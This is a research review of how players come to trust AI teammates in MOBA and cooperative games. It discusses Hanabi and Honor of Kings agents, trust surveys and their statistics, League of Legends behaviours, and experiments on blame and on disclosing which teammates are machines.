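A readable partner probably matters more in Hanabi than in a MOBA. In Hanabi, the partner takes half the turns, and players depend on that partner to learn what cards they hold. In a MOBA, players can see their own hero and be useful in a lane without understanding their teammates. A strong agent's kills also help the team whether or not the player knows why it attacked. And because a player has four teammates, one who is hard to read does less harm than a hard-to-read sole partner would.

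Predictable agents are easier for teammates to follow, but they are also easier for opponents to exploit. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional games testers could consistently beat DeepMind's agents by learning their preferred routes and coordinating around them. In a MOBA, the enemy could similarly ambush an agent that always takes the same path to the dragon. Hanabi doesn't have this problem because it has no opposing team. Signals that only teammates can see could help, since they let an agent announce an unusual plan without revealing it to the other team.

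A MOBA player has a second or two to decide whether to follow a teammate into a fight, while a Hanabi player can take a minute to work out a strange move. Players may need to understand a MOBA teammate less well overall, but much faster at critical moments.

The effect of experience may not carry over from Hanabi to MOBA games either. In Hanabi, experts disliked the learned agent most, but in the RLHG study, the top-30% players rated the ordinary WuKong agents lower than the top-1% players did. Perhaps weaker MOBA players notice that a strong agent has abandoned them but, unlike stronger players, can't see why.

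### What should a test measure besides winning?

To find out what players want apart from winning, researchers could make two agents win equally often with people and see which one the players prefer. They could do this by adjusting the opponents. In Gao and colleagues' study, the advantage of MCC agents over standard ones was worth about 84 Elo points for teams with one top-1% player. Opponents 84 points stronger would bring the MCC teams down to the standard agents' win rate. If players still preferred the MCC agents, extra wins couldn't be the reason. (A match against a stronger team might feel different even at the same win rate, so this wouldn't be a perfect control.)

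Attig and colleagues offer two questionnaires for the ratings, each with versions for human and AI partners. The first has 14 statements about a partner's behaviour in one activity, such as whether the partner made its aims clear, was reliable and responded to guidance. The second has nine statements about the sense of being a team, including what the player contributed, so it would help to detect a match that four superhuman agents won while the player watched.

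Questionnaires can't fully separate a partner's cooperativeness from its strength, though. Across the Hanabi games and a separate test with chatbots, people's ratings of a partner's cooperativeness and competence had an average correlation of 0.74. In Hanabi, answers to the questions about the player's own contribution were also inconsistent with each other. Their reliability was between 0.37 and 0.50, below the usual minimum of 0.7, so a low score on those questions could mean several things.

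Some of the same qualities would be easier to measure in play. Researchers could pause a recorded match and ask the player where the agent will be in 20 seconds. If players guess an agent's position as well as they guess a human teammate's, the agent is readable in practice, whatever they say about it. To measure influence, researchers could compare what an agent does after a signal with what it would have done without one, which would exclude signals to do what it was already doing. They could also let players choose a teammate for the next match. That choice would probably be more informative than a rating, particularly if winning earns the player money or rank.

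#### Simulated players

Tests like these need many people, and researchers would like to compare many versions of an agent before recruiting anyone, so *CollabBench* uses language models as the players. The researchers set five personality traits, including openness and extraversion, to low, medium or high for each simulated player, and had several models act out these personalities in a household game and a version of Overcooked. They grouped similar behaviour and had a language model summarise each group as a player profile.

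Another language model then checked whether each profile's reasoning matched its personality and whether its actions matched its reasoning. For each game, the profile received

$$5 - \alpha_p D - \alpha_p^m D^m + \alpha_r L$$

where $D$ is the total penalty for acting out of character, $D^m$ is the largest single penalty, and $L$ is the number of reasoning steps. The last term keeps long games from scoring badly just because they contain more opportunities for a mistake. The researchers kept the highest-scoring profiles, and experts checked them.

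With varied partners, teams needed 9.3% more steps in the household game and scored 23.1% lower in Overcooked than with uniform partners. A test with only one kind of partner would not have shown this difference. *CollabBench* also records how much the results vary and how much text an agent produces, alongside the language-model ratings it uses as a reward. Training improved the agents' efficiency by 19.5% and their ratings by 24.4%.

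But a consistent character isn't necessarily a realistic one. The researchers' example of an inconsistency is a player with low openness who often sends messages. A real player with low openness might say nothing for ten minutes, then send five signals in a row because three enemies are attacking their tower. A filter that removes such behaviour leaves out some of the moments when a teammate matters most.

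Using language models for the players, the judge and the agent may also hide errors the models share. All three might treat a warm message as good teamwork when a real player would find it irritating in the middle of a fight.

Results from other simulations are mixed. Simulated partners exaggerated the benefit of human data in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked experiments, but the simulated player in the RLHG study correctly predicted that the agents would help people with their personal goals. That player was trained on recordings of real matches. *CollabBench* uses language models instead, partly because such recordings are scarce for cooperative games. Companies that run MOBAs have millions of recordings, so they could train simulated players on them and check the results against new matches.

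## What do players expect from an AI teammate, and what predicts their trust?

Experiments with trained agents have mostly involved a few dozen players each, while questionnaires can reach hundreds, including people who have never had an AI teammate. In one survey about multiplayer online games, people wanted an AI teammate to be skilled, to share their understanding of the game and to communicate. In another, people who trusted AI teammates more also tended to feel a rapport with them, enjoy playing with them and think the game supported their use. Some respondents were probably describing teammates they had only imagined, and opinions can change once people play with a real one.

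### What players say they want

In *'An Ideal Human'*, Zhang, McNeese and colleagues (2021) surveyed 213 people about AI teammates in multiplayer online games and followed up with 20 interviews. Kennedy and Phillips (2023) report in *The Participation Game* that the respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The respondents were therefore not a random sample of players, and the survey covered multiplayer games in general, not just MOBAs.

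People wanted an AI teammate to have the skills the game requires, share an understanding with its human teammates, communicate, and behave and perform like a human. In a MOBA, shared understanding might mean recognizing, without being told, that the team is about to go for the dragon. The standard Honor of Kings agents ignore signals, so they would meet only some of these expectations, which is consistent with their low ratings.

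Respondents had mixed feelings about AI teammates but were generally positive about playing with them in future. Their willingness depended partly on their existing attitudes to AI and partly on their experience of playing with other people, which could make them more or less willing. A player whose teammates often quit may welcome an AI that stays until the end, but someone who always plays with four friends has no open slot for one.

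Kennedy and Phillips also report that respondents preferred an AI teammate to an unknown human if the AI could help them win. The comparison is between a useful AI and a stranger of unspecified ability, so someone who dislikes playing with machines could still agree.

A better survey question would state the win rate with each kind of teammate. Suppose a player's team wins 50% of matches with a stranger as the fifth player, and the survey offers an AI teammate at various win rates instead. A player who switches to the AI only when it wins 56% would give up about six percentage points to play with a human. One who switches at 47% would give up three points to avoid strangers. The answers would show how many people prefer a human and how strongly, though only for hypothetical matches.

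Players can also team up with friends instead of strangers or an AI. The shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds began adding AI opponents to some matches in 2020 to help newcomers, who kept losing to experienced players. The University of Florida (2026) describes these opponents as slightly worse than the average human player. *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, the study behind that account, found that players became more engaged and teamed up with friends more often, with stronger effects among novices. People who had initially preferred random teammates also became more likely to play with friends. Because the AIs were opponents, the findings aren't direct evidence about trust in AI teammates. But players who can bring friends may have little use for an AI teammate, even if they would much prefer one to a stranger.

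### Which attitudes go with trust

Hou, Hou and Cai (2023), in *Exploring Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in the Context of Multiplayer Online Games*, looked for attitudes that predict trust in AI teammates and the intention to cooperate with them. Their online questionnaire, distributed through WeChat and similar sites, received 500 responses, of which 423 passed the attention checks. Most respondents (73.3%) were between 20 and 30, and 83.0% had been to college. Respondents needed a basic knowledge of multiplayer games such as Honor of Kings, League of Legends, the shooter Crossfire or the role-playing game World of Warcraft.

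The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which has two parts. The measurement part turns answers into scores. Nobody can observe trust directly, so the questionnaire included three statements about it, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The model combines the three answers into one trust score, on the assumption that they all reflect the same attitude. It does the same for seven other attitudes, using 22 statements altogether.

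The structural part is a set of equations that connect the scores. Hou and colleagues drew arrows from six attitudes to trust, and from trust to the intention to cooperate. The model then estimates a number for each arrow, called a path coefficient:

| What people rated | Meaning | Path coefficient to trust | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating conditions | Help and resources for using AI teammates, such as support from the game platform | 0.295 | $p < 0.001$ |
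| Rapport | A personal connection with AI teammates | 0.193 | $p < 0.01$ |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence in one's own ability to use AI | 0.165 | $p < 0.01$ |
| Peer influence | The example of friends, family and colleagues | 0.165 | $p < 0.05$ |
| Enjoyment | Pleasure in interacting with AI teammates | 0.122 | $p < 0.05$ |
| Human-likeness | Seeing AI teammates as real people and looking to them for emotional support | 0.034 | Not significant |

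The coefficients are in standard deviations, so if two people differ by one standard deviation in enjoyment but score the same on the other five attitudes, the model predicts that their trust differs by 0.122 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of trust were 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, the predicted difference would be only about 0.15 points for enjoyment and 0.35 for facilitating conditions.

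A second equation predicts intention, $I$, from trust, $T$, and self-efficacy, $S$:

$$I = 0.683\,T + 0.227\,S + \text{error}$$

Self-efficacy is therefore connected to intention both directly and through trust. Multiplying the coefficients along the path through trust and adding the direct one gives a total of $0.165 \times 0.683 + 0.227 \approx 0.34$. The total for facilitating conditions is $0.295 \times 0.683 \approx 0.20$, although they have the largest coefficient for trust. If the paths were causal, building players' confidence would increase their willingness to cooperate more than anything else in the table would.

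Hou and colleagues therefore recommend training people to use AI and providing an instruction manual and a support department. Few players are likely to read a manual for a teammate, but some practice matches could serve the same purpose. According to *Preparing for Tomorrow's Teamwork*, a study that draws on esports, research on such training is limited. Much of it borrows from the training of human teams and ignores how the needs of experts and beginners differ.

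The order of the coefficients is also less certain than it looks in the table. If the $p$-value for peer influence was between 0.01 and 0.05, as the reported threshold suggests, the coefficient's standard error was at least 0.064. Its 95% interval then covers at least the range from about 0.04 to 0.29, which includes the estimates for rapport, enjoyment and self-efficacy.

#### What an explained variance of 0.755 means

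Together, the six attitudes account for 75.5% of the variance in trust scores. Predicting each respondent's trust from these attitudes, instead of guessing the average for everyone, cuts the typical error roughly in half, from one standard deviation to $\sqrt{1 - 0.755} \approx 0.49$. The figure does not measure how much of respondents' trust these attitudes cause.

An explained variance this high is surprising next to such small coefficients. If the six attitudes were unrelated to one another, the explained variance would be the sum of the squared coefficients, which is only 0.19. The rest arises because the attitudes overlap heavily. In general, the explained variance equals

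$$R^2 = \sum_i \beta_i r_i$$

where $\beta_i$ is an attitude's path coefficient and $r_i$ is its plain correlation with trust. The six coefficients add up to 0.974, so the correlations must average about $0.755 / 0.974 \approx 0.78$, giving more weight to the attitudes with larger coefficients. People who scored high on trust mostly scored high on everything else too.

These attitudes may really be that closely related. But all the answers came from one questionnaire, so a general liking for AI, or a habit of agreeing with statements, would raise all the scores at once. Hou and colleagues consider this kind of bias unlikely to be a major concern because no two attitudes had a correlation of 0.9 or more, but that test is lenient. If a single general attitude correlated at 0.88 with every score and nothing else connected the scores, they would correlate with each other at about 0.77 and pass.

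### Does a teammate need to seem human?

Seeming human appears to add almost nothing to trust (coefficient 0.034), although Hou and colleagues had expected a positive effect. They suggest that teamwork in these games depends on coordinating actions and that players and AI teammates had little means of communicating, so trust depended on whether the AI understood the player's goals and acted accordingly. They advise designers to work on rapport and enjoyment instead of making AI more human-like.

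The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the coefficient compares people with the same rapport and enjoyment. Suppose a teammate that jokes in a human voice makes players feel more connected to it and therefore trust it more. The gain would be counted under rapport, and the coefficient for human-likeness would be near zero. Hou and colleagues could not detect this indirect effect because their model had no path from human-likeness to rapport. Talking teammates have also become far more capable since 2023, so seeming human may matter more now.

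This result does not necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' survey, in which people wanted human-like behaviour, because the two surveys may be about different things. An agent can play like a human, by going where a good player would go and leaving a monster for a teammate who needs it, without anyone mistaking it for a person. In Hanabi, people preferred a program that followed human conventions, though it had no voice or personality.

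Other evidence is similarly divided. Blaha and Morris, in *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, drew on ratings by more than 1,100 users of commercial smart technology, which is quite unlike a game. They described a good teammate as one that was reliable, competent and communicative, did its own tasks, helped when someone was overloaded, and also built human-like relationships with the user. The National Academies committee, by contrast, considered it misleading to give an AI system human-like features, because AI differs from people in many ways. A designer could follow both to some extent by giving a MOBA agent human habits of play but no human backstory. Players would then know roughly what to expect in a fight, and would have less reason to expect human judgement in other situations.

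### Does enjoyment lead to trust?

People who reported more enjoyment in Hou and colleagues' questionnaire also reported more trust. Hou and colleagues write that enjoyment positively affects trust, but the direction of that effect comes from their theory, and a questionnaire that people fill in once can't show it.

Trust could instead increase enjoyment. A player who trusts an agent to defend the tower can fight in another lane without worrying, and probably has more fun as a result. Something else could also raise both. Someone who won their last few matches with AI teammates may remember them as enjoyable and reliable, even if neither impression affected the other. The model controls for the other five attitudes, but not for past results or the strength of the bots each person has met.

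The model might fit just as well with the arrow between enjoyment and trust reversed. With only two standardised scores and a correlation of 0.6, predicting either one from the other gives a coefficient of 0.6 and explains 36% of the variance.

To separate the two, researchers could add entertaining voice lines to one Honor of Kings agent for a randomly chosen half of its players and leave its play unchanged. If those players enjoyed their matches more and trusted the agent more, then, barring chance, the voice lines caused both differences. The voice lines might still have raised trust in some way other than through enjoyment, such as by making the agent seem more intelligent. Surveying the same players several times over a few weeks would also show whether enjoyment rises before or after trust.

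The survey also did not measure behaviour. Its strongest coefficient, 0.683, connects trust with people's stated intentions, and Hou and colleagues call for research that tracks whether intentions lead to actual use.

### Imagined teammates and real ones

Respondents to Hou and colleagues' questionnaire had to know the games, but they didn't need to have played alongside an AI. Some may have been thinking of a bot that replaced a disconnected teammate, and others may have had no particular AI in mind. The questionnaire also treated AI teammates as one category, whereas people who have just played with two agents often judge them very differently. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, the same top-30% players rated one agent below human teammates and another above them. Participants in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* played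 four Hanabi games with each of two agents before comparing them, and the researchers excluded the first game with each agent from their analysis. Participants in both studies judged the agents after playing with them, so their ratings don't show what they would have said beforehand.

In a small chess experiment, people were unenthusiastic about their AI teammate even after good results. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) used a variant in which two partners share one side. The "brain" names a type of piece, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. People could choose their role on every move, and the AI took the other. They won 13 of 21 games, lost 4 and drew 4. Yet their trust in the AI averaged 3, which the researchers interpret as a lack of trust, and satisfaction averaged 2.72.

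Participants' satisfaction averaged 2.72 with a standard deviation of 1.73, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that all of them were dissatisfied. If everyone had scored 3 or less on a scale starting at 1, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.7 with that average. Some participants must have been quite satisfied and others not at all, so the average describes neither group well.

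Players' expectations can also change how they judge an AI teammate. *Understanding the Effect of Expectation Disconfirmation on Trusting Intention in Human-AI Teams* (2025) treats trust as developing through whether experience meets initial expectations. If an agent makes a sensible choice in seven fights out of ten, a player who expected five will probably be pleased, while a player who expected nine may stop following it. The generally positive attitude that Zhang and colleagues found towards future AI teammates could therefore lead to disappointment as easily as to satisfaction. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same players before and after their first matches, which nobody appears to have done in a MOBA. There also seems to be no recent large survey of what MOBA players expect.

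Professional players of EA FC, a football game formerly called FIFA, have much more experience to draw on. *Human-autonomy-teaming in e-sports* (2026) describes interviews with professional players and coaches from several European leagues. In the game's usual competitive mode, a person controls one footballer at a time while the program moves the rest of the team. The researchers concluded that this arrangement meets the main criteria for a human-machine team. Many of the themes in the interviews matched earlier research on teamwork. Others had received less attention, including how the partners adapt to each other, how people train for the partnership, and how a sense of team identity forms.

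These interviews show that experts find it natural to use the language of teamwork for software they use every day, but they don't show how much the experts trust it or what would make them trust it more. EA FC players also have much more control than MOBA players. An EA FC player who dislikes what a computer-controlled defender is doing can usually switch to that defender and take over, while a MOBA player can't take control of an AI teammate.

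### Trust that shows in what players do

Researchers can also measure trust from what players do in online games, without asking them about it. In the role-playing game EverQuest II, characters can carry only a limited number of items, so players buy houses to store the rest and can give others access. *Dynamics of Trust Reciprocation in Heterogenous MMOG Networks* (2013) treats each permission as a sign of trust. The levels range from "Trustee" at the top to "Remove" at the bottom. Players who grant access put something valuable at stake, as the usual definitions of trust require.

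*Understanding Co-evolution in Large Multi-relational Social Networks* (2014) used server logs from January to September 2006, which contained a trust network of 72,446 house-access permissions among 51,428 characters. Only 24.4% of the 181,488 characters that traded with others appeared in this network, so players evidently traded with many people they did not let into their houses.

*Trust Me, I'm an Expert* (Ahmad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2011) probably studied trust between human players, in which case it has no bearing on AI teammates. Kennedy and Phillips describe it as showing that networks of trust develop between human players and AI characters, and that these networks partly reflect homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. But the EverQuest II studies recorded permissions between player characters, which people control, and the 2011 paper seems likely to have used the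 same kind of data. *Trust Amongst Rogues?*, by members of the same group (Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues), also concerns trust among people, in this case gold farmers, who collect virtual goods to sell for real money.

The method could still be useful in a MOBA. Letting players choose their teammates would serve the same purpose as lending houses, especially if they had to decide who plays the jungle, a role whose mistakes can hurt every lane.

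## How is trust gained and lost during a match, and who gets the blame?

Surveys measure attitudes to AI teammates in general, but a player's trust in a particular teammate can change during a match. Most of the evidence on how comes from human strangers playing together in League of Legends. These players expect little conversation, are wary of strangers who talk a lot, and judge teammates mainly by what they do, so an AI teammate would not have to meet a very high standard. There is less evidence about blame, and it comes from much simpler games.

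### What makes a stranger seem trustworthy?

For *Effects of Social Behaviours in Online Video Games on Team Trust* (2022), van Rhenen, Centeio Jorge and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed six League players about what affects their trust in teammates. They used Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, in which people judge others by their ability, their benevolence (whether they mean well towards you) and their integrity (whether they keep to principles you accept). The interviews produced a list of 82 behaviours, from buying the right items to making a character dance.

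Three researchers then sorted the behaviours by whether they showed good or bad ability, benevolence or integrity, and by type, such as strategy, communication or toxicity. Most of the behaviours involve play rather than conversation. Teammates gain trust by placing wards (devices that reveal part of the map), helping in another player's lane, or turning up when the team fights for the dragon, all of which an AI agent could do without talking.

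The researchers reduced the list to 20 behaviours so that they could count them in recorded matches. They dropped "making the right tactical play" as too vague, and emotes because finding every one would have taken about two hours per match. In a pilot, seven players recruited through Reddit each sent in a match and answered 15 questions about how trustworthy their teammates had seemed.

The pilot found no significant link between behaviour and trust, but with only seven people, a correlation had to be at least 0.75 in size to be significant. In the published data, the more players joined fights over the dragon or Baron, another powerful monster, the less the participant trusted their teammates, which is the opposite of what was expected (a correlation of about −0.58, $p \approx 0.18$). This is probably chance, but the list is still a set of players' opinions, not a tested measure of trust.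 Nobody in the seven matches deliberately died to the enemy, so the pilot couldn't test how much that matters.

### When players talk and when they keep quiet

In *Less Talk, More Trust* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues watched 22 people in South Korea play ranked League matches with strangers and asked them during play why they had just sent or ignored a message. Strangers in League have no voice chat, so they communicate through text, signals called pings, emotes and votes on whether to go for a major monster or surrender.

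Players said very little while choosing champions, even when they doubted a teammate's choice, because they didn't want to start the match with an argument. In the early game, most assumed that everyone knew their job. They sent pings constantly, for instance to warn that an enemy had left a lane, but rarely discussed plans. Players typed more in the middle of the match, when they had time while waiting to respawn, mostly to comment on what had gone wrong. Once the result was clear, winners congratulated each other and losers argued.

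Players also often didn't respond to teammates or share their plans. Teams called dozens of votes on major monsters, and none got more than three votes. Some players hadn't noticed the vote, and others thought the situation would change before it finished. Several preferred to answer by moving to the monster. Players sometimes started typing a message, stopped to react to a fight and never sent it. Players who were doing badly also kept their plans to themselves because they felt only those doing well had the right to lead.

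Many players distrusted talkative teammates even when the messages were friendly, which may surprise designers of talking agents. The players expected these teammates to turn hostile if the match went badly. One participant at first admired a teammate for not criticising a poor partner, but that teammate later began criticising everyone. Participants wanted signs that a teammate was still trying to win, and two of them valued this commitment above skill.

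An AI teammate doesn't give up after a bad fight, and it won't insult anyone if its makers have been careful. Nearly all the women in Lee and colleagues' study had received derogatory remarks or doubts about their ability from players who guessed their gender, and some had changed their username or way of writing to avoid this. These women might have more reason than most players to welcome a teammate that only sends pings, but this is an inference, because the researchers did not ask about AI teammates.

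The wariness seems to apply to chat more than to signals. When Gao and colleagues' MCC agents play with one human, they send that player three signals a minute in total, or 0.75 per agent. League players send their most common ping, "On My Way", about 0.27 times a minute, and they also use many other pings. The agents' rate is therefore not obviously excessive, and players in the MCC study followed more than 70% of the agents' signals.

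The participants were in a laboratory with a researcher asking questions, which may have made them politer or quieter than usual. They also lost 14 of the 22 matches, and people who are losing have more to complain about.

An AI agent that silently follows its own plan has a fault that many human players share. Horizon CDT, a British centre for doctoral training, describes studies of League of Legends and World of Warcraft players who started with their own idea of what the team should do, didn't tell the others, and then ran into teammates with incompatible plans.

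### Four ways coordination breaks down

No study appears to have made an AI teammate commit a particular error in a MOBA and measured how much trust players lost. The Delft list suggests what players would find lacking with each kind of error, and tests of agents provide some indirect evidence.

#### The agent ignores a signal

If a player signals for help at the dragon and the agent keeps killing minions, the closest behaviour on the Delft list is not joining a fight when it is possible to. The interviewees also listed ignoring chat, which the researchers classed as toxic, along with insults and threats.

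There is fairly good evidence that players dislike agents that ignore their signals. Players in Gao and colleagues' study gave these agents low ratings and much preferred the MCC agents. But the study measured preference, not trust, so it is an inference that ignoring signals also lowers trust. A single missed signal probably does little harm, because human teammates miss them all the time, but if an agent never responds, the player soon learns that signalling is useless.

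#### The agent takes a resource

The Delft list includes killing another player's minions and "taxing", which means helping in someone's lane and then taking some of the minions there as payment. The researchers treated both as selfish and evidence of poor integrity. The list also includes the behaviour missing from both, giving up resources to help a teammate.

RLHG agents, which sometimes left monsters for the player, got much better ratings than WuKong agents, which competed for them. But RLHG agents also joined more of the player's fights, so the monsters may explain little of the difference. In the Delft pilot, the researchers counted this kind of selfishness in only two of the seven matches. The participants in those two matches gave average trust scores of 3.27 and 2.07 out of 5, so the pilot doesn't show whether selfishness affects trust. The link is plausible, but the evidence for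 it is what six people said in interviews.

#### The agent starts a fight alone

Players saw starting a fight with nothing to gain as a sign of poor skill. When a team's main damage dealer went off alone, they saw it as a sign of poor benevolence, presumably because four other people depend on that hero staying alive. In both cases, the agent has failed to check that its teammates are close enough to follow, or to warn them that it is about to attack.

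For AI teammates, this link is only an inference, and it could be wrong for strong agents. A fight that would be reckless for a person may be safe for an agent that aims perfectly. Lee and colleagues found that players give more weight to teammates who are doing well, so they might tolerate an agent with ten kills attacking alone, though they could still die trying to follow it.

#### The agent retreats without warning

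A player may attack because an agent is walking towards the same enemy, only for the agent to turn back. The Delft interviewees valued teammates who commit to a play. One of Lee and colleagues' participants described the same problem with human teammates, who "seem to move towards me but then turn around". Some acknowledged the participant's ping but still didn't come.

This may well be the most damaging of the four breakdowns, because the player has already risked an attack that is worthwhile only if the agent is likely enough to stay. An agent that never comes is less useful, but at least the player knows not to attack.

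The evidence that a sudden retreat confuses people comes from human teammates. MCC agents could also retreat suddenly, since they don't complete every command they accept, but nobody has reported how often they left a human in the middle of a fight. Having the agent signal a second before it retreats would be an easy improvement, and researchers could test it by switching the signal on for half the matches.

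### Do people make AI teammates into scapegoats?

Players can only reduce their trust by the right amount if they know who caused the problem. Merritt, Tan and colleagues (2011), in *Are artificial team mates scapegoats in computer games*, looked at whether a teammate's supposed identity affects whom players hold responsible. Sixteen people played versions of a team game with teammates that were human or AI, or that they only believed to be so. Believing that a teammate was human rather than AI changed how people assigned credit and blame, and made them misjudge its skill.

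*Closing the Gap* (Ong, 2014), a thesis from the same laboratory in Singapore, lists the 2011 study among several in which people treated human teammates more favourably than AI ones. This pattern fits the idea of the AI as a scapegoat. But the 2011 study was qualitative and had only 16 participants, so it can't show how much extra blame an AI teammate gets.

#### Protecting a teammate without realising it

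Players may treat AI teammates more fairly than they say they do. In *Protecting artificial team-mates* (Merritt and McGee, 2012), 32 people played a cooperative game twice, once with an AI and once with a teammate they believed was human. Players could protect their teammate by shouting at an enemy to draw its fire. The great majority said afterwards that they had done this more for the human, but according to the game's logs they had done it more for the AI.

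The experiment probably used Capture the Gunner, a game Ong describes that offers the same kind of choice. Two players must each touch a gunner without getting shot. If either is hit, the game ends for both. A player can press a key to make the gunner 50% more likely to aim at them, which gives the other player a better chance of getting close.

Under rules like these, players may protect a teammate without feeling any goodwill toward it. A player who thinks the AI is incompetent has a good reason to protect it, because its death ends the game for both of them. People might then remember helping the human because they cared more about doing so, even though they had helped the AI more often. Merritt and McGee's result doesn't establish this explanation, but it does show that what players say about how they treated a teammate can be the opposite of what they did.

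#### Sacrificing a teammate for points

The AI does worse when helping the teammate conflicts with the score. Ong tested this with 73 students and a game called Defend the Pass, in which two players shoot at 30 monsters trying to get through a gap. Each monster killed earns the team 10 points and each one that escapes loses it 55, so stopping one more monster is worth 65. Before each game, the student placed the teammate either safely behind a block or in the gap, where it made the monsters easier to stop but was certain to die.

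Each student played five games with an AI and five with a supposed human on the network, in alternating order. Both were the same program, so any difference came from what the students believed.

| Version of the game | AI sacrificed | Supposed human sacrificed | Significance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown | 71% | 55% | $p < 0.01$ |
| Score hidden | 51% | 44% | $p \approx 0.07$ |

(Ong prints the 51% figure as 55% in one place, but only 51% corresponds to a whole number of the 180 games.)

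Ong concludes that hiding the score reduced the difference in treatment, but the reduction could be chance. The gap was 16 percentage points with the score shown and about 7 with it hidden. Calculated from the reported statistics, the 95% interval for the 9.5-point reduction runs from about −2 to 21. Students also found it emotionally harder to decide the supposed human's position than the AI's, and hiding the score made almost no difference to that. On a scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 3.8 and 1.8 with the score shown and 4.0 and 1.9 with it hidden.

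MOBA players can see kills, deaths and gold throughout the match, so their situation is closer to that of the students who saw the score. If the result carries over, a player may be quicker to leave an AI to die defending a tower than to leave a human stranger. That could be sensible for the team, but it would give the AI more deaths on the scoreboard, which might make it look like a worse teammate.

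### Blaming the wrong AI

When a MOBA team includes several AI agents, the player has more teammates to blame for a defeat, and the cause may lie 20 minutes before the end. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a simpler version of this problem in a naval battle game. The AIs in that game were advisers rather than teammates, because the human made the final decisions.

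The player had five aircraft to use over seven minutes. Each minute, one AI recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player then had 30 seconds to choose. Aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes and could not return, so sending too many early left the carrier exposed later. Thirty people each played six games, and the researchers analysed data from 26 of them.

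People changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one. They often failed to identify which decisions had caused the failure and tended to blame one of the two AIs, so they changed decisions that had little to do with it.

The design made it particularly hard to judge the advisers because the easy games used poorly trained AIs and the medium and hard games used fully trained ones. A player could therefore do well with bad advice and badly with good advice. The same could happen in MOBAs, where the matching system often gives winning teams stronger opponents. But the design may make people seem worse at assigning blame than they would be with AIs of constant quality.

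A similar mistake could happen in a MOBA, as in this example with invented numbers. A team has a 50% chance of winning when a player calls for an attack on the dragon. The call is bad and lowers the chance to 40%. An agent refuses to join and saves a tower in the top lane instead, which raises the chance to 43%. The other four lose the fight, and later the match. The player remembers that the agent didn't come, even though its decision improved the team's chance of winning.

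A replay could make this easier to see by marking the moments when WuKong's running estimate of the team's prospects fell most. These estimates may be wrong, especially for teams of people who play differently from the agent, and a player who distrusts the agent may not believe them. But even rough estimates would draw players' attention to the whole match, not just the last fight.

Another option is for the agent to accept the blame. Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf had 60 people play a cooperative game with a humanoid robot that blamed either itself or the person for failures, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. People judged the robot more positively when it blamed itself. Similarly, one League player in Lee and colleagues' study apologised for mistakes because teammates otherwise refused to come and help.

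An apology could make an agent more pleasant to play with, but it could also mislead the player. If an agent apologises for a fight that the player should never have started, the player is more likely to start another one. They may also trust the agent less in situations where it was right. A brief "couldn't reach you in time" would be safer than a general apology, if it is true.

### Does trust just follow the result?

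In the team chess study, *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, people who won rated their trust in the AI at 3.36 on average, while the others rated it at 2.44. The sample was small, so a few people could account for much of the difference. The design also allows a more rational explanation than people giving the AI credit for wins and blaming it for everything else.

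The AI partner always played at a rating of 1500, a decent club level, while the opponent's rating was as close as possible to the participant's own. Participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. By the Elo formula, the AI playing alone should beat a 400-rated opponent more than 99% of the time and a 2200-rated one less than 2% of the time, so it greatly helped the weakest players and held back the strongest. If the weaker players won more often, the winners may have trusted the AI more because it had in fact helped them more.

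Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after discussing the game and its key moments in an interview, which probably kept the result and the AI's mistakes fresh in their minds. They had little else to judge the AI by, because they did not know how strong it was.

The Delft pilot shows no such pattern among human teammates. The five participants who won gave their teammates an average trust score of 2.55, and the two who lost gave 1.73 and 3.47, an average of 2.60. With only two participants who lost, the pilot can't rule out a large effect of winning or losing on trust.

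Researchers could separate the effect of the match result on trust from the effect of the agent's play by showing people the same recorded fight and telling a random half of them that the team went on to lose. If that half trusted the agent less, the result alone would be the cause, since everyone saw the agent play the same way.

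## Does it matter whether players know which players are machines?

Believing that a teammate is a machine can make a game less enjoyable, even if the teammate plays the same way. The most direct evidence is a small experiment from 2011. Later studies of disclosure (telling players that another player is a machine, or how strong it is) had far more participants or used newer AI. But they tested opponents, or a companion that did no useful work, so they are weaker evidence about teammates.

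### Separating play from belief

When people compare a human teammate with one they know to be an AI, they are reacting both to how each one plays and to what they believe about it. To separate the two effects, researchers can describe the same AI as a human to some players and as a machine to others. Let $R_{AI,human}$ be the average rating of an AI that players believe is human, and name the other combinations in the same way. Then

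$$R_{human,human} - R_{AI,AI} = (R_{human,human} - R_{AI,human}) + (R_{AI,human} - R_{AI,AI})$$

Players may rate an AI teammate lower than a human one because of how it plays, because they know it is an AI, or both. Suppose they give 4.2 out of 5 to a human teammate, 3.1 to an AI they know is an AI, and 3.8 to the same AI when they think it is human. The AI's play then accounts for 0.4 of the 1.1-point gap, and its label for 0.7. Most comparisons measure only the total gap. Attig and colleagues' Hanabi study, for instance, can't show how much of the human's small lead over the rule-based agent came from the label.

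In *Choosing human team-mates*, Merritt, McGee and colleagues (2011) tested whether believing a teammate is human changes how players experience a game. Forty people played a real-time cooperative game twice, once with a teammate they knew was an AI and once with a teammate they believed was human. Both teammates were the same kind of AI and behaved essentially alike. Participants much preferred the supposed human and reported significantly more enjoyment and cooperation in the games with it.

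Because each person played under both labels, differences in how generously people rate can't explain the result. But this design also drew attention to the labels, so players may have guessed what the researchers were interested in or felt that they ought to prefer the human. The reports of better cooperation may also be inaccurate, since players in a later experiment from the same group misremembered which teammate they had protected more. Attitudes to AI may also have changed a lot since 2011.

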